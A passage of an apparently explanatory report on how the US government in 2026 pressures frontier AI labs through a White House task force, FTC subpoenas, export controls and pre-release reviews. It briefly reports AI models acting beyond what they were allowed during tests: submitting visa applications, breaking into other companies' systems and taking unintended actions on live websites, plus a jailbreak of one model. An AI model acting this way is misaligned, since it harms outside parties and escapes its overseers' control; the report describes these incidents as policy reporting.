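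One option is a self-regulatory body. Jay Clayton, the director of national intelligence, may let industry leaders set one up, according to *CFR outlines priorities for White House AI task force* (Daws, 2026). Clayton once chaired the Securities and Exchange Commission, which supervises such a body for stockbrokers. That body writes rules and fines its members, and a broker who deals with the public generally has to join. A similar body for AI could bind every lab without the government giving any of them an order, but Congress would probably have to make membership compulsory.

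By early December the White House had set a deadline for the promised audits, giving frontier developers until 31 December to hire external safety auditors, according to *The strongest AI bills yet* (Hashim, Irwin and Ford, 2026). Anthropic and OpenAI may have little left to do. Anthropic said in October that it had given six staff of METR, an organisation that tests AI models, access much like an employee's, and in November OpenAI announced agreements with four outside assessors. It is unclear whether these arrangements meet the government's requirement, or what would happen to a company that missed the deadline.

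### The Super Intelligence Force

On 4 October Trump announced the Super Intelligence Force, which would set this deadline. It coordinates federal work on AI and reports to him and his chief of staff, Susie Wiles. On the day of the accord he had ordered agencies to say "super intelligence" instead of "artificial intelligence". Xinhua's *Trump announces new federal task force to coordinate AI efforts* (2026) names three officials who lead the force with Clayton: Andrew Ferguson, the FTC's chairman; Emil Michael, the Pentagon's chief technology officer, who had negotiated with Anthropic over military use; and Scott Kupor, who runs the federal personnel office.

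The Force issued its first directive within about a week. *Trump AI directive sparks questions* (Gold, 2026) reports that it told AI companies to report any rogue behaviour by their products and correct it immediately. A State Department spokesman said that a model Anthropic was testing had submitted visa applications. By August, Anthropic, OpenAI and Meta had each disclosed that models had broken into other companies' systems during tests.

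The Force's leaders warned that late notification, poor repairs and "a failure to take responsibility will not be tolerated". The warning's effect on Anthropic is hard to judge, because on 9 October the company had already published its own account of Claude's unintended actions on real websites, *Investigating unintended model actions in our evaluations and internal use* (2026), and said it had cut off live internet access for all its internal evaluations.

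The Force held its first official meeting on 15 October and adopted a charter that gives it 120 days, until 12 February 2027, to decide how the government should handle the technology. Stan (2026), in *Super Intelligence Force starts work with a 120-day clock*, reports that the Force asked the president's science advisers to study risks but, according to the White House, discussed no new laws or rules. Michael is to build a system for labs to give early warning of hacks, jailbreaks and other problems. In June, officials first heard about the Fable 5 jailbreak from Amazon, not from Anthropic.

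A day after the meeting, Michael vowed to use export controls and other executive tools against companies that did not cooperate, according to The Information's *Pentagon’s Emil Michael Vows Export Controls if AI Labs Don’t Cooperate*. He cited past limits on exporting encryption and on foreigners' use of technology, and said the Justice Department could also take action (Stan, 2026, *Emil Michael says export controls can keep AI labs in line*).

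Michael cited the example of Anthropic, which he said came under export controls within two hours of refusing to withdraw a jailbroken model. Anthropic says more than four hours passed between the ultimatum and the letter, so his figure is right only if the company refused late in the afternoon. Officials had described the June order as a response to an emergency, but four months later Michael, one of those officials, presented it as a warning to every lab.

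The threat has a legal weakness because export controls are meant to keep sensitive technology from foreigners. A lab that had only filed an incident report late could argue that the government was using the controls to punish something unrelated, although its models might be offline while it made that argument.

Michael also criticised AI companies that ask for regulation, describing them as wanting the government to stop them from doing something dangerous so that their rivals would not do it first. A lab in that position might welcome a restraint if it applied to every lab.

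### The Federal Trade Commission's demands

The FTC can punish unfair or deceptive business practices, and it has used that power to investigate the labs. CBS News reported in *FTC issues subpoenas to Anthropic and OpenAI over safety incidents* (2026) that the agency had demanded documents from Anthropic and OpenAI in a probe that began in the summer. The agency reportedly wanted records of safety incidents, safeguards and privacy policies. Later in October, it demanded testimony from Anthropic's executives and said people at other AI companies had received similar demands, according to Axios' *The FTC is demanding Anthropic execs testify in expanding AI safety probe* (2026).

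A company can ask the FTC to narrow or withdraw such a demand, but otherwise it must comply. If it doesn't, the agency can ask a federal court to order compliance, and a company that disobeys the order risks contempt. The FTC's demands are therefore more like the directives Yahoo received in 2007 than like the White House's requests, except that the labs can talk about them.

The investigation could also give the September accord some legal force. The FTC has long treated companies' broken privacy promises as deception. If a lab tells the public that independent auditors check its models but hires none, the agency could make the same argument.

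Ferguson's seat on the Force combines the two kinds of pressure. A lab deciding whether to go along with one of the Force's requests is dealing with an official whose agency may be reading the lab's internal documents. No evidence has emerged that Ferguson has offered leniency in return for cooperation, but a company's lawyers could have the investigation in mind even if he never mentioned it.

### Voluntary review or licensing in all but name

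The White House maintains that labs take part by choice and that it approves nothing. *The Trump Administration Has Created a De Facto Licensing System*, from the Center for American Progress, a liberal think tank, argues that the arrangement is voluntary in name only. It concedes that no single step amounts to licensing, but argues that the government now decides which standards a model must meet, who gets it early and when the public can have it. It also argues that the June export controls showed every lab the consequences of refusing.

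The think tank worries most about favouritism. Because the rules are secret, it argues, officials could count the Republican National Committee as a trusted partner before an election but not the Democratic National Committee, or delay one company's model while a competitor's went on sale. These cases are hypothetical, but a company that suspected such treatment would have no published standard to cite.

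The administration's political opponents are not the only critics who describe the vetting as licensing. Adam Thierer of R Street, a free-market think tank, also wrote of a "behind-closed-doors de facto licensing regime" and thought it would be more arbitrary than anything the Biden administration had done.

Under a licensing system, companies must normally ask before they act, an agency can refuse, and companies that go ahead anyway face a penalty. The labs' conduct provides some evidence that they must ask first. OpenAI limited GPT-5.6 because officials asked it to, and waited until they were satisfied before launching it generally. Google said on 21 July that it had given the government its 3.5 Flash Cyber model before release. These episodes make it hard to believe the White House's claim that timing and scope rest "entirely" with the companies.

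There is less evidence of the other two. The government has delayed models, but it is not known to have refused one permanently. No lab has openly declined a review and released its model anyway, so nobody knows what the penalty would be. Anthropic's experience does not show this, because the company had let the government test Fable 5's safeguards before the launch.

This may be worse for a lab than a licence, which a company can usually rely on until the agency revokes it for a stated reason. Anthropic had cooperated with the testers, but that gave it no such protection when the government changed its mind.

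The Center for American Progress wants the government to keep the power to stop a release. It accepts that the action against Mythos may have been legitimate and asks Congress to create a temporary power to restrict models, with public disclosure, access to the courts and perhaps a congressional override.

By early December, members of Congress had three serious proposals for a regulator in the Commerce Department that could block dangerous models: Representative Lori Trahan's FRONTIER Act, Senator Adam Schiff's MONITOR Act and a draft SAFE AI Act. Under Schiff's bill, a developer of an advanced model would need approval before releasing it. *Policy can still work on short timelines* (Hashim, Irwin and Ford, 2026) describes this as formalising the administration's current approach. According to the same paper, Trahan's revised bill also covers the risk from AI that improves itself. California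 has proposed its own emergency shutdowns and independent monitors for labs, and none of the three federal bills would override stronger state laws.

### Telling the government first

In early December 2026 Anthropic and OpenAI announced that they had each found mathematical weaknesses in some of the cryptography that protects the internet. In their *Joint statement from Anthropic and OpenAI on recent advances in cryptography* (2026), they said they had made the discoveries separately while testing unreleased models and had told the US government before the public. They did not name the algorithms, and they are keeping their methods secret. Hashim and colleagues reported that after the disclosures the NSA urged "immediate" action to upgrade cryptography standards.

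Two competitors held back the same kind of result and took it to the same government, though no known order required it. They had good reasons of their own. Security researchers usually warn those who can fix a flaw before publishing it, and only the government could move its own networks to safer codes. The companies might have done the same without the June order or the Force. But the Force had warned in October that it would not tolerate late notification, so a lab that published first would have taken a political risk as well as a technical one.

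The arrangement also let officials control who else learned the details. Britain's cybersecurity agency confirmed the discovery after a briefing from the US government, The Record reported in *UK cyber agency confirms new encryption threat* (2026). The NSA breaks foreign codes as well as protecting American ones, so it could benefit as long as the methods stay secret.

### Influence on what the labs build

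Most of these measures concern who tests a finished model, who gets it first and when it goes on sale. No known measure requires a lab to train a particular model or abandon a training run. The companies signed an accord that Basu summarizes as a message to press ahead.

Officials have had more influence on the safeguards around models. Fable 5 came back from the June shutdown with a stricter filter because the government had objected to the earlier version, although the underlying model was the same. The FTC could go further, since Anthropic has said that the agency's investigation might lead to changes in how the company designs its models.

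The NSA's threshold depends on hacking ability, so it also gives labs an incentive to make their next models worse at finding software flaws to avoid a month's review. The test is classified, so a company would have to ask officials whether it had done enough. No lab is known to have weakened a model for this purpose, and if a lab that sells coding tools did so, its products would lose useful abilities.

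The Center for American Progress fears that officials will secretly demand changes to what models tell users as a condition of release. It points to Trump's executive order against "woke AI", which set political neutrality standards for models that federal agencies buy. Nobody has produced evidence that reviewers have demanded such changes to a model for the public. A company could sue over such a demand on First Amendment grounds, but it would have to do so just before a launch, against officials who had threatened to take uncooperative labs' products off the market.

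The science advisers' report for the Force may bring the government closer to influencing how models are designed. Its three subjects are cybersecurity, biological risks, and "model control and accountability". Requirements on how a model accepts correction or shutdown would affect how labs train models, and labs could not meet them by delaying a release or shortening a list of partners.
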